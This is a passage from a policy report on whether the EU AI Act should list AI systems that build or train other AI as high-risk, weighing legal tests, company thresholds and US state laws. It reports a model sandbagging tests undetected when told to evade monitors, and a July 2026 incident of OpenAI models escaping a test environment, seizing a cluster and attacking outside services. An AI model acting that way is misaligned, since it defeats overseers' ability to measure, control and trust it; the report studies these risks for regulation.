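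| Robustness and security | The agent must work reliably and resist tampering | The same, with a rule on feedback loops that may not cover a new successor |

The duty on data in the amended Article 10, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only the data used to develop the high-risk system itself. If a coding agent writes practice questions for a chatbot, the article covers the data that trained the agent but not the questions. In a closed loop, the successor also becomes a builder, so the article would cover the data its predecessor wrote for it, and the company would have to check that data for errors and bias. But an ordinary check would find nothing wrong with the lists of numbers that taught a model to prefer cats.

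Companies have to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for tracing a fault. If a company built a new generation every four months and kept logs only for the minimum period, it could delete all of the first generation's logs before the fourth began work. An authority could argue that the purpose of an AI-building system calls for much longer storage.

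Human oversight would be the most demanding duty, and the hardest to judge. At OpenAI, agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday in August 2026. A researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise, and gives several reasons why supervising it is difficult. Article 14 requires a system that people can understand well enough to oversee, and that they can override or stop, but it sets no minimum review time. A company could meet those requirements with a good dashboard and a stop button while its staff understood little of the code they approved, which a comprehension audit would expose.

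Article 15 comes close to describing the problem of inherited faults. If a system continues to learn after it enters service, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. That wording fits an agent that keeps retraining itself better than it fits a team that trains a successor from scratch, because the successor is a separate system and the team itself may learn nothing.

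The conformity assessment would make the biggest difference. Each successor that took over the work of building AI would be a new high-risk system, and the company would have to assess it before putting it into service, even for its own use. Unlike a yearly review, this would place a check between generations however quickly they followed one another.

The weakness is that the company could probably carry out the assessment itself. If it gave the job to the agents that had built the successor, they could miss the faults they missed while building it. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring an outside assessor for the new area. For companies that make both the model and the agent, the AI Office would then be responsible for the assessment and would appoint a qualified body to do it at the company's expense.

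### Who can change the list

The Commission can add or modify entries in the eight existing areas by a *delegated act*, which does not require the full legislative procedure. The act enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three more months.

The Commission could perhaps use this power to address a small part of the problem. It could argue that designing credit-scoring models belongs to the existing area of essential services, and add systems meant for that purpose to the high-risk list. The new entry would cover the lender's tuning service but not the systems that cause most concern, such as a team of agents that trains a general-purpose model.

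Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, responded to the Commission's original proposal for the Act in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They recommended deleting the condition that systems added to the high-risk list must fall within its eight existing areas, because nobody could anticipate all the effects of a general-purpose technology that was developing so fast. They also wanted the Commission to be able to add systems that threaten society as a whole, even when the effect on any one person is small or hard to detect, such as a digital assistant that promotes certain products or ideas over others. The Dutch organisation ALLAI similarly warned in *AIA in-depth #3a* that fixed areas made the draft less future-proof.

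Lawmakers kept the limit in Article 7, and the 2026 amendment left the article unchanged. Clarke and colleagues had also asked for a fixed timetable for revisions, and the final Act has one. Under Article 112, the European Commission must check the list every year. It must also report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to add new areas. Only Parliament and the Council can add an area, through new legislation.

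The August 2028 deadline is a long way off given how fast AI is improving. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks nearly 50 times as long in August 2028 as in December 2026. But the Commission can propose new legislation at any time.

Amending the AI Act to add a new high-risk area could be slow. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, warns that it could reopen the whole Act to negotiation, and notes that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act entered into force only eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But its main purpose was to postpone duties that were about to begin, so lawmakers had a deadline. A new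 high-risk area would have no such deadline and would probably meet more opposition.

Lawmakers could also amend Annex III through a separate law on AI-building systems, or bring these systems under product-safety law and so under Annex I. Cabral thinks the second route could be costly or unnecessary for some systems. It would be a poor fit for research agents, because they are not part of any physical product and most existing product-safety laws contain little that applies to them.

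Removing a use from the high-risk list is easier than adding a new area to it. The Commission can remove a use by delegated act if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could therefore reverse a listing that proved unnecessary, but companies would already have paid to comply with it.

Cabral would prefer to replace the closed list with a test in which each provider assesses the risk of its own system. The uses now in Annex III would still count as high-risk unless they met the existing conditions for an exemption. The test could cover a research agent without a decision to add new areas to the list. Cabral argues that it would also be more predictable for companies with long development cycles, because they could apply it years before release.

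One objection to the test is that providers would have an incentive to find their own systems safe. Cabral replies that authorities could enforce the test, and that a closed list also lets providers stop thinking about risk once they find their system isn't on it. That is a fair criticism of the list. But for AI-building systems, the test would require the companies that most want to automate their research to estimate the same unmeasured probability.

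### Harm at one remove

One argument against high-risk status is that the law can instead regulate the systems that an AI-building system produces, since those are the ones that might reject a loan application or misread a medical scan. Annex III of the EU AI Act offers some support for this argument, because its entry on elections excludes tools whose output people "are not directly exposed" to, such as software for organising a campaign.

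But the list doesn't apply this principle consistently. A system that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, although it affects the parties only through the judge's decision. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes malfunctions that lead to harm indirectly. Lawmakers evidently thought that some systems deserve checks even if they can cause harm only through a person or another system.

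Regulating only the finished system works well when that system is itself high-risk and its provider is careful. It works less well when a thousand lenders use the same tuning service, because each lender has to find the same fault alone. Classing the tuning service as high-risk would make its supplier look for the fault once and report serious incidents to an authority. It would also help when the finished system is an ordinary chatbot with no high-risk use, because the chatbot itself doesn't need a conformity assessment.

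The objection also assumes that one can judge each system separately. *Risk-Based Approach*, a commentary written before the Act's adoption, criticised the Act for leaving out risks that arise when several AI systems interact, even if each poses little risk alone. An example is a chain in which one model writes the training data, a second filters it and a third grades the results. High-risk status would only partly solve this problem, because the duties would still apply to one system at a time.

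### Products and research

High-risk rules are written for products with a stable design and a known use. A research agent may change every week, and much of what it tries fails. The exemption for changes planned in advance would not help much, because the work is meant to find out what to change.

Companies do put AI systems into service for their own use, however, and a lender has to assess its credit model even if it never sells it. Pistillo suggests that internal use can be a system's intended purpose if the provider means to use it that way. A company that set up a team of agents to train its next model could state that purpose clearly, even if it could not predict which experiments the agents would run. Constant change remains a practical problem, and a workable rule would have to specify which changes are large enough to need a new assessment.

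The exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research would still apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment did not change it. The exemption would protect many academic experiments, but its limits are vague. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that if the Act applies to science, current research might count as high-risk and bring a "cascade of obligations".

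That warning would matter more if AI-building systems were on the high-risk list. At present, a university group that builds a tool for designing neural networks faces few consequences if it misjudges the exemption, because few duties apply to the tool anyway. If these systems were listed, the same mistake could mean that the group had put a high-risk system into service without an assessment. Lawmakers would need to clarify the exemption before they list these systems, or at the same time.

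### Overlap with the systemic-risk rules

For agents that run on a model with systemic risk, high-risk status would require work similar to what the model's provider already has to do.

When one member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware that could harm critical infrastructure, the European Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger sufficiently, and set the idea aside for monitoring. A company could similarly argue that existing rules sufficiently cover agents that run on a model with systemic risk.

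The argument that systemic-risk duties already cover these agents is strong for an agent that runs on a model already sold in the EU. It is much weaker for an agent that runs on an unreleased model, because companies can dispute whether the duties apply to that model. The Act covers internal systems more clearly than internal models, so high-risk status would apply to many internal agents even if that dispute remained unsettled.

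High-risk status would also cover a company that builds a research agent around someone else's model. That company has no systemic-risk duties unless it heavily modifies the model, yet it decides what the agent may do and which code it can change. The systemic-risk rules also don't specifically require automatic logs or a way to stop an agent while it is working.

A company with two sets of duties would not necessarily have two supervisors. The amended Article 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, generally makes the AI Office the sole supervisor when one company makes both the model and the system. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They have few duties to enforce for research agents today, and adding such agents to the high-risk list would give them more. The office could also accept one risk assessment for both sets of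 duties where the content is the same, though this would be of little use to companies unless the legislation made it explicit.

### Small firms and open-source tools

A broad high-risk entry for AI that designs or trains AI could cover thousands of ordinary tuning tools. The supplier of an AutoML service would have to assess, document and register the service, and would probably raise its prices. A small lender using the service would have to oversee it and follow the supplier's instructions, in addition to its duties for its credit model.

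The Act lets small firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, lets many of them run a simpler quality management system, and sets lower maximum fines for them. These measures make the duties cheaper to meet, but some duties would still serve no purpose for simple tools. For example, a tool that tries 50 settings and reports the best one has no plans that anyone needs to interrupt, so requiring a way to interrupt it would not help.

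High-risk status would be a bigger problem for open-source tools. The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk. Volunteers who maintain popular tuning libraries could therefore take on the duties of a provider, with no income from the libraries to pay for compliance. Some would probably withdraw their libraries.

I find no good reply to this objection that keeps the entry broad.

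Most of the evidence of compounding risk concerns agents with wide freedom of action and models that train other models, and very little concerns simple search tools. A narrower entry on the high-risk list could leave those tools out.

### AI that does the compliance work

Compliance may also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will take over many of the tasks that regulation creates. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that this automation would reduce the conflict between safety and cost.

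They acknowledge the cost of regulation, citing estimates that an average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks and that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave the market. The first figure covers regulation of every kind, so it doesn't show what high-risk status would cost an AI company. The second is more relevant, because small toolmakers may also find it easier to leave the market than to comply.

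An AI system could do much of the work the high-risk duties involve. It could test another system for weaknesses, run standard evaluations, monitor for security incidents, write reports for regulators and track changes in the law. It could not guard a data centre, and O'Keefe and Frazier expect some costs to remain even when AI has automated many tasks.

One proposal is to use *automatability triggers*, under which a rule takes effect only once AI can bring the cost of complying with it below a set level. This would protect small firms from rules imposed too early. It fits AI-building systems less well, because an AI system that can test models, interpret the results and document them can also do a good deal of AI research. A trigger could therefore delay the rules until these systems were already capable enough to need them.

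If a company's research and compliance agents run on the same model, they may also share blind spots, and the automated reports could be cheap and complete but repeat the research's errors. Automation is safest for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as collecting logs and filling in forms. To judge whether a successor is safe, a company would need a different model, data that the builder had never seen, or people who understood the work. Those cost more, so automation would save the least on judging safety, which is the most important part of the assessment.

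### Moving the work abroad

Some American commentators fear that strict rules would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, especially to China. O'Keefe and Frazier think this concern is worth weighing but note that China also regulates its AI industry. The EU's position is different because the companies with the strongest models are American, so much of the work that a new entry would target already takes place outside the EU.

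High-risk status would apply to some work done outside the EU. A company that ran research agents in Texas and sent the code they wrote to engineers in Paris would have to meet the high-risk duties for those agents, because the EU AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

The company could respond by keeping the code away from Paris. Its European engineers could then no longer help or use its best tools, while the agents in Texas would carry on as before. The company could still sell the finished model in the EU, subject to the systemic-risk rules.

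A commentary published by Stuff calls for world leaders to work together to restrict some kinds of AI research, because a pause works only if everyone takes part. The same problem limits what the EU can achieve alone, though more for some duties than for others. A company has little reason to move its research out of the EU to avoid keeping logs that its agents already produce. It has a much stronger reason to move if an outside assessor can delay each new generation of its systems for weeks while its competitors continue.

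## Where could the legal line be drawn?

A high-risk entry for every AI system that helps make AI would cover hobbyists' tuning libraries, filters that remove spam from training text, and the code completion in an engineer's editor. A narrower entry needs a test that an authority can apply to a particular system. The test could be based on what the system does, which decisions it takes without approval, how capable it is, how capable the resulting AI is, or how much research speeds up. AI companies' own safety rules already use the system's capability and the research speedup.

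### What the system does

A law based on function could cover "any AI system intended to design, train, improve or evaluate another AI system". That wording includes the lender's tuning service, the large model that writes training data, the coding agent and the team of agents, but also much routine software. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) saw the same problem with the term "self-improvement", since any AI project includes some automatic optimisation of its code.

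The wording still does not cover general assistants, such as the one that trained a language model for Conitzer. A lawmaker could replace "intended" with "used", but the supplier would then not know in advance whether the law covered its product, so the duties would have to fall on the company that used the assistant to design or train other AI systems.

Anthropic applies a narrower function test to its customers. It limits how well Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 help with "frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips, according to the models' system card, or safety report (quoted in Willison, 2026). A law with similar wording would not cover the lender, because a credit model is not a language model.

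A developer could evade the narrow version by splitting the work into smaller requests. A request to multiply large tables of numbers faster looks much the same whether the code is for forecasting weather or training a language model. AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training by speeding up this kind of multiplication.

### Which decisions nobody approved

A second option is to base the line on how much people still decide. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a ban on AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues).

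A rule against every unapproved decision would cover even simple tools. Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 network designs, and no person approved them one by one. The law would therefore have to list the decisions that matter. It could cover an AI system that does any of the following, while developing another model, without prior approval from a person who understands the decision:

- starts a training run above a set amount of computing power
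- changes the tests or monitoring that people rely on to judge a model's safety
- sets the goal that a new model trains towards
- puts a new model to work on AI development

The tuning service does none of these things in any serious sense if the computing limit is high enough, while a team of agents in a closed loop does all of them. Whether the coding agent does them depends on its permissions, which an authority could check against the company's access records.

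This test misses faults in work that someone did approve, such as a hidden trait in a list of numbers. It is also easy to satisfy on paper. A manager who approves 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A company could also approve six months of agent research with one signature. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless, so the test depends heavily on the words "who understands the decision". An authority would need something like their comprehension audits to enforce that requirement.

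Companies are moving away from approving each change individually. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who puts Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Companies could still work this way if the law required people to approve a short list of decisions, but not if it required them to approve every change.

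### How capable the builder is

A law could instead cover "any AI model able to do the work of a mid-career AI research engineer". This test applies before the model has built anything, so an authority could act early. It also applies to a capable model that only answers customers' questions.

Several companies have written thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its policy on severe risks, has two levels for "AI self-improvement". OpenAI (2026) said in May of that year that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 each have two levels for machine-learning research. Amazon has a single threshold, which Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) quote in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*.

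| Company and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
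| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with a higher level of security |
| Anthropic, lower | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Stronger security and a written case about the risk of misaligned behaviour |
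| Anthropic, upper | AI progress speeds up so much that two years' worth takes one | A further rise in security, and another written case |
| Amazon | The model can "fully automate the research, development, and deployment of frontier models" posing severe risk, with no need for human researchers | Additional safeguards or a pause in deployment |

Some of these levels also measure the speed of research, so they combine two tests. Either the superhuman agent or the fivefold speed-up is enough to reach OpenAI's level. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one.

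Turning a job description into a measurement is difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported results on five groups of tasks: finding bugs in OpenAI's research, writing fast routines for its own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model, and competing in data-science contests. The first group consisted of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

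None of these tasks directly measures the effect of giving every researcher a good assistant. That would require comparing researchers who have the model with researchers who don't. OpenAI therefore has to judge how test results translate into help at work. In the same month, it announced its "automated research intern", which can do work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. No test marks the boundary between an intern and a mid-career engineer.

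Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra over that boundary, rating it High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level. OpenAI released both models the day it published the rating. A High rating for self-improvement requires security controls but, unlike a High rating for cybersecurity, does not require safeguards against misuse before release.

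OpenAI has not rated any model Critical for self-improvement, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was the first OpenAI model to do so. The framework prescribes the same halt for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, paused work that didn't comply, and then released it. A halt can be short when the company that has to stop also decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

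*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the Critical level is too permissive and that OpenAI certifies its own compliance. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator. The GPT-6 Astra card likewise reports outside tests for biology and cybersecurity but only OpenAI's own for self-improvement. The article also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". The omission is awkward because OpenAI's own criteria require a tracked capability to be measurable.

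A law could fix the first problem by requiring outside testers, but a model might still hide what it can do. When OpenAI's testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. This doesn't show that models do so on their own, but it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A developer could also get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

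Tests go out of date too. OpenAI replaced one older self-improvement test because models were close to the maximum score, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable. A statute that named a test would need amending each time that test was replaced.

### Amazon's test of Nova Premier

Amazon's assessment of its model Nova Premier shows what applying such a threshold involves. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon gave the model open-ended machine learning engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench. Each problem came with partly written code and a limited computing budget, and the model worked alone.

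In one task, Nova Premier had to restore part of a language model that somebody had deliberately damaged. It worked out the size and number of the layers from error messages, but submitted a model that crashed during scoring. In another, it had to make a training script run faster. It found several sensible changes, such as processing more examples at once, but struggled to combine them into a script that worked from start to finish. In the third, it had to rebuild a language model using only a short list of permitted operations. The rebuilt model ran, but performed no better than the starting version.

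Amazon also put copies of Nova Premier into 100 simulated research projects, where they worked together or competed. It used AI judges to check for unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards.

| | Nova Premier | Nova Pro (predecessor) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with behaviour flagged for review | 32.2% | 17.4% |
| Simulations with at least one flag | 56% | 33% |

Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and concluded that none crossed the threshold. METR then examined the records of six RE-Bench tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. It agreed that the model had not crossed Amazon's threshold. But because the filters active during the simulations might have hidden what the model could do, METR recommended repeating some of the simulations without them.

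The conclusion is convincing for Nova Premier, which could not finish individual tasks, let alone replace a research department. The assessment is much less useful for locating the line, because Amazon gave no score at which a model would have failed. The share of flagged agents nearly doubled from one model to the next, but this does not count toward the threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace researchers rather than how it behaves.

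Amazon also describes Nova Premier as a "teacher for model distillation", meaning that it can be used to train other models, yet it was far below Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. A capability test that covers only full automation would exclude such models, although a teacher model can pass faults to the models it trains even if it cannot run an experiment.

### How capable the product is

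A fourth test is based on what the AI-building system helps to make. A law could cover "any AI system used to develop a general-purpose model that takes more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, or that its developer expects to match the most advanced models". The $10^{25}$ threshold is the one above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The second criterion covers models that reach the same ability with less computation.

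This wording covers the coding agent in a leading laboratory and the team that trains a successor, but not the lender's tuning service or the large model that teaches a small one about tax. It is also practical, because companies plan their largest training runs in advance and know what they hope to get from them.

However, the same wording would include trivial tools. If the laboratory used an open-source library to choose one setting for its next big model, the library would count as an AI system used to develop that model, and so would the small program that filters the laboratory's web pages. Used alone, this test would move the burden from small lenders to the people who maintain free software.

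It would also miss research on small models. In one of the tests on GPT-6 Astra, the agent gets a single chip and has to train a small language model as quickly as possible. If an agent found a technique that also works on large models, a person could copy it into the code for the company's next large model, which the agent never touched. A company could avoid the rule by keeping its agents on small experiments and having staff apply the results to large models. Lawmakers could cover research "intended for use in" a large model, but the company might not know in advance which results it would use.

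### How much faster research goes

The last test measures acceleration in AI development, the result that worries people most. A law could cover "AI systems used in research by a developer whose models have improved, for three months, at more than twice their average rate in a fixed base period". It would apply however the company achieved the acceleration, so nobody could avoid it by renaming a product or splitting a project.

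A threshold based on the pace of development would measure the company rather than the individual AI system. It would cover code completion as well as research agents in a fast-moving laboratory, but nothing in a slower one, even if agents there ran a closed loop badly. It also would not address the faults that AI systems inherit from the systems that design or train them, which can build up at any speed.

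The choice of multiple also matters. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. The lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twofold but possibly 1.3 or 3 times, is currently too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic is clearly below the fivefold threshold.

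The higher threshold might not be met until late, because the speed-up has to last "several months". OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a generation of progress in four weeks. If "several months" means three, a company could finish three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it met the threshold.

The choice of base period also matters. If progress was 50% faster in the later of two possible base periods, a company progressing at twice the later rate would be progressing at three times the earlier one. Companies also control much of the evidence, and a company facing legal duties would have more reason to withhold it than Anthropic had when it redacted METR's report.

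The critique of OpenAI's threshold suggests a measure that outsiders can take, METR's time horizon. Developers would have to halt when a model's horizon reached two months of skilled work. At about 167 working hours a month, that is 334 hours. The longest horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months, so models would reach the limit in

$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{334}{27}\approx 13\text{ months},$$

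or around the end of 2027. But the estimates are imprecise near the top of the range. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, a similar error could lead an authority to act about four months early or nine months late without knowing it. METR's newer tasks may have narrowed the range. The proposal is still better than a fivefold speed-up that nobody has defined, because an independent body can run the test and publish the method.

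A law could not simply adopt one of the metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, because none of them has an agreed threshold.

### Schemes with several levels

A law doesn't have to put every system on one side of a single line. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson, director for AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations means considering how a company sets up a system as well as how good its model is. The same model might need few safeguards in a chat window and many once it can start training runs.

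The institute has not settled what those safeguards should be. Its page *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute is working with developers and researchers on guidance.

The Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* (Huxiu, 2026) is more specific and proposes five levels. It first appeared in July in a channel of the Economic Observer newspaper, and is a commentator's proposal, not government policy. In the last column of the table, this report adds the closest case involving AI systems that design or train other AI systems.

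| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | No extra restrictions | A model writes training data in a project that people run |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and logs | The tuning service, AlphaEvolve |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside testing | A coding agent with freedom to choose its changes |
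| 4 | Does most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audit | A team of agents whose major steps people approve |
| 5 | Complete recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment | A team that trains its own successor in a closed loop |

The column adds four "gates". The first limits an AI system's authority to modify itself and do original research. The second controls its access to important resources, such as computing power. The third separates the stages of development so that no single system can propose, make and judge a change. The fourth requires human approval for every major change. The column also calls for tamper-proof records of experiments, prompt reports of anomalies, real access for outside bodies, named responsible people, and liability insurance that rises with the level.

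The third gate is the most useful addition to the tests above. It addresses shared blind spots, and an authority can check it from a diagram showing which systems build and which evaluate. It would work best if the separate systems also ran on different models. The column criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy proposals for starting from model capability and catastrophic risk and not breaking the loop. Amazon's threshold has the same weakness.

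The levels are less precise. Level 2 would require a small lender to isolate and log a tool that tries 50 settings, which seems excessive. The boundary at level 4 depends on what "most" means. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%, so the company could be well below or well above the boundary, depending on which figure counts. A short list of decisions, like the one in the autonomy test, would make the boundary easier to identify.

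### What 25 researchers thought of firm limits

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were in universities. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

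Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, working from a chart in the same paper, count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The counts probably differ because long conversations can be sorted into categories in different ways. They are also rough, since one author devised the categories alone and Claude sorted the responses for the charts.

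The group split over red lines, and even supporters saw three problems. One was how to specify them. A forecasting researcher argued that making a red line more concrete leaves it "more decoupled" from the danger it is meant to capture. For example, OpenAI's 41 bugs are concrete, but a model could fix them all without being able to run a research programme.

Another problem was enforcement. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The remaining worry was that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. One participant expected any threshold set in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company researcher was more favourable, describing red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

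Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Their suggestions included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated research, and more visibility into models that companies use internally. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for themselves, which would make such reports more important.

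The interviews took place when models could complete tasks of a few hours at most, and participants may care more about the subject than those who declined. The specification problem applies to any legal test. The worry about timing applies more to a ban than to a high-risk class, because a company in that class takes on duties but can continue its research. If lawmakers set the line a year too early, companies would have to keep logs and carry out assessments for an extra year.

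### Four cases and five tests

The table applies the tests to the four cases. It uses the list of four decisions to test autonomy, OpenAI's High level to test the builder's capability, and the twofold line to test acceleration.

| Case | Function | Autonomy | Builder's capability | Product's capability | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML service tunes a lender's credit model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
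| Large model writes training data for a small one | Covered | Not covered | Depends on the large model | Not covered | Depends on the company |
| Coding agent edits a laboratory's training code | Covered | Depends on its permissions | Depends on its model | Covered if the code trains a leading model | Depends on the company |
| Team of agents trains a successor | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if the successor is a leading model | Depends on the company |

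A legal line based on function alone would treat all four cases alike. One based on the builder's capability can rank the second case as higher risk than the third, if a very strong model writes harmless tax questions while a weaker one edits the training code of a leading laboratory. One based on acceleration would mostly distinguish between companies.

Function, product and autonomy together separate the cases best. Lawmakers could use the first two to decide whether the law applies. It would cover an AI system only if someone is using it to design, train or evaluate a model that the model's developer expects to be among the most capable. This would exclude the lender and the tax model. Lawmakers could then use autonomy to decide how much the law requires. A coding agent might need only logs if an engineer reads every edit, but one that can change safety tests without approval would need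 a full assessment, as would the team of agents. The open-source library that sets one number for a large model would be covered but would make none of the listed decisions, so lawmakers could exempt it from all duties.

The other two tests are more useful as triggers for further checks. If a new model is rated High, the law could require the company to have outsiders test it before giving it any of the listed permissions. If the measured speed of research doubles, the law could require the authority to review whether the list is still long enough.

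This combination has two drawbacks. First, it depends on what a developer "expects" of a model, so an authority would need to see the company's plans, and it could still miss agents that do all their work in small experiments. Second, it leaves out a tuning service that makes the same mistake for a thousand lenders and a teacher model that passes a hidden trait to many small models. These faults matter, but they call more for a duty to test the tool and warn its users than for a check on who controls the next generation of AI.

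## What have governments and companies chosen instead?

Most of the main American measures regulate the company that trains an advanced model, whatever it uses the model for. Several therefore apply to models that the company never sells, and it is doubtful whether EU law covers such models. None of the main American measures creates a high-risk class for AI-building systems. The laws in force mainly require companies to publish their plans and report accidents. The measures that would slow or stop a loop of self-improvement are still bills, proposals or promises.

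### State laws on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of that internal risk. These duties would apply to such a company if its agents trained a successor, even if it sold neither model.

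The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A bias that one model passes to the next would normally fall outside the definition.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. A company can describe its internal safeguards without revealing how much of its research AI agents do.

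IFP cites a July 2026 incident as an example of what these laws miss. Unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 agents took part and OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover the breach. IFP believes neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. That is a serious gap, because incidents with in-house models are the best evidence a regulator could get about systems it cannot test.

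The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, which has revenue of $500 million. The maximum fine for breaching the EU's high-risk duties would be at least 15 times as large.

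The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. By contrast, the EU's high-risk rules would probably let a company assess its own research agent. However, a company that built a new generation of AI systems every four months would complete three generations between annual audits.

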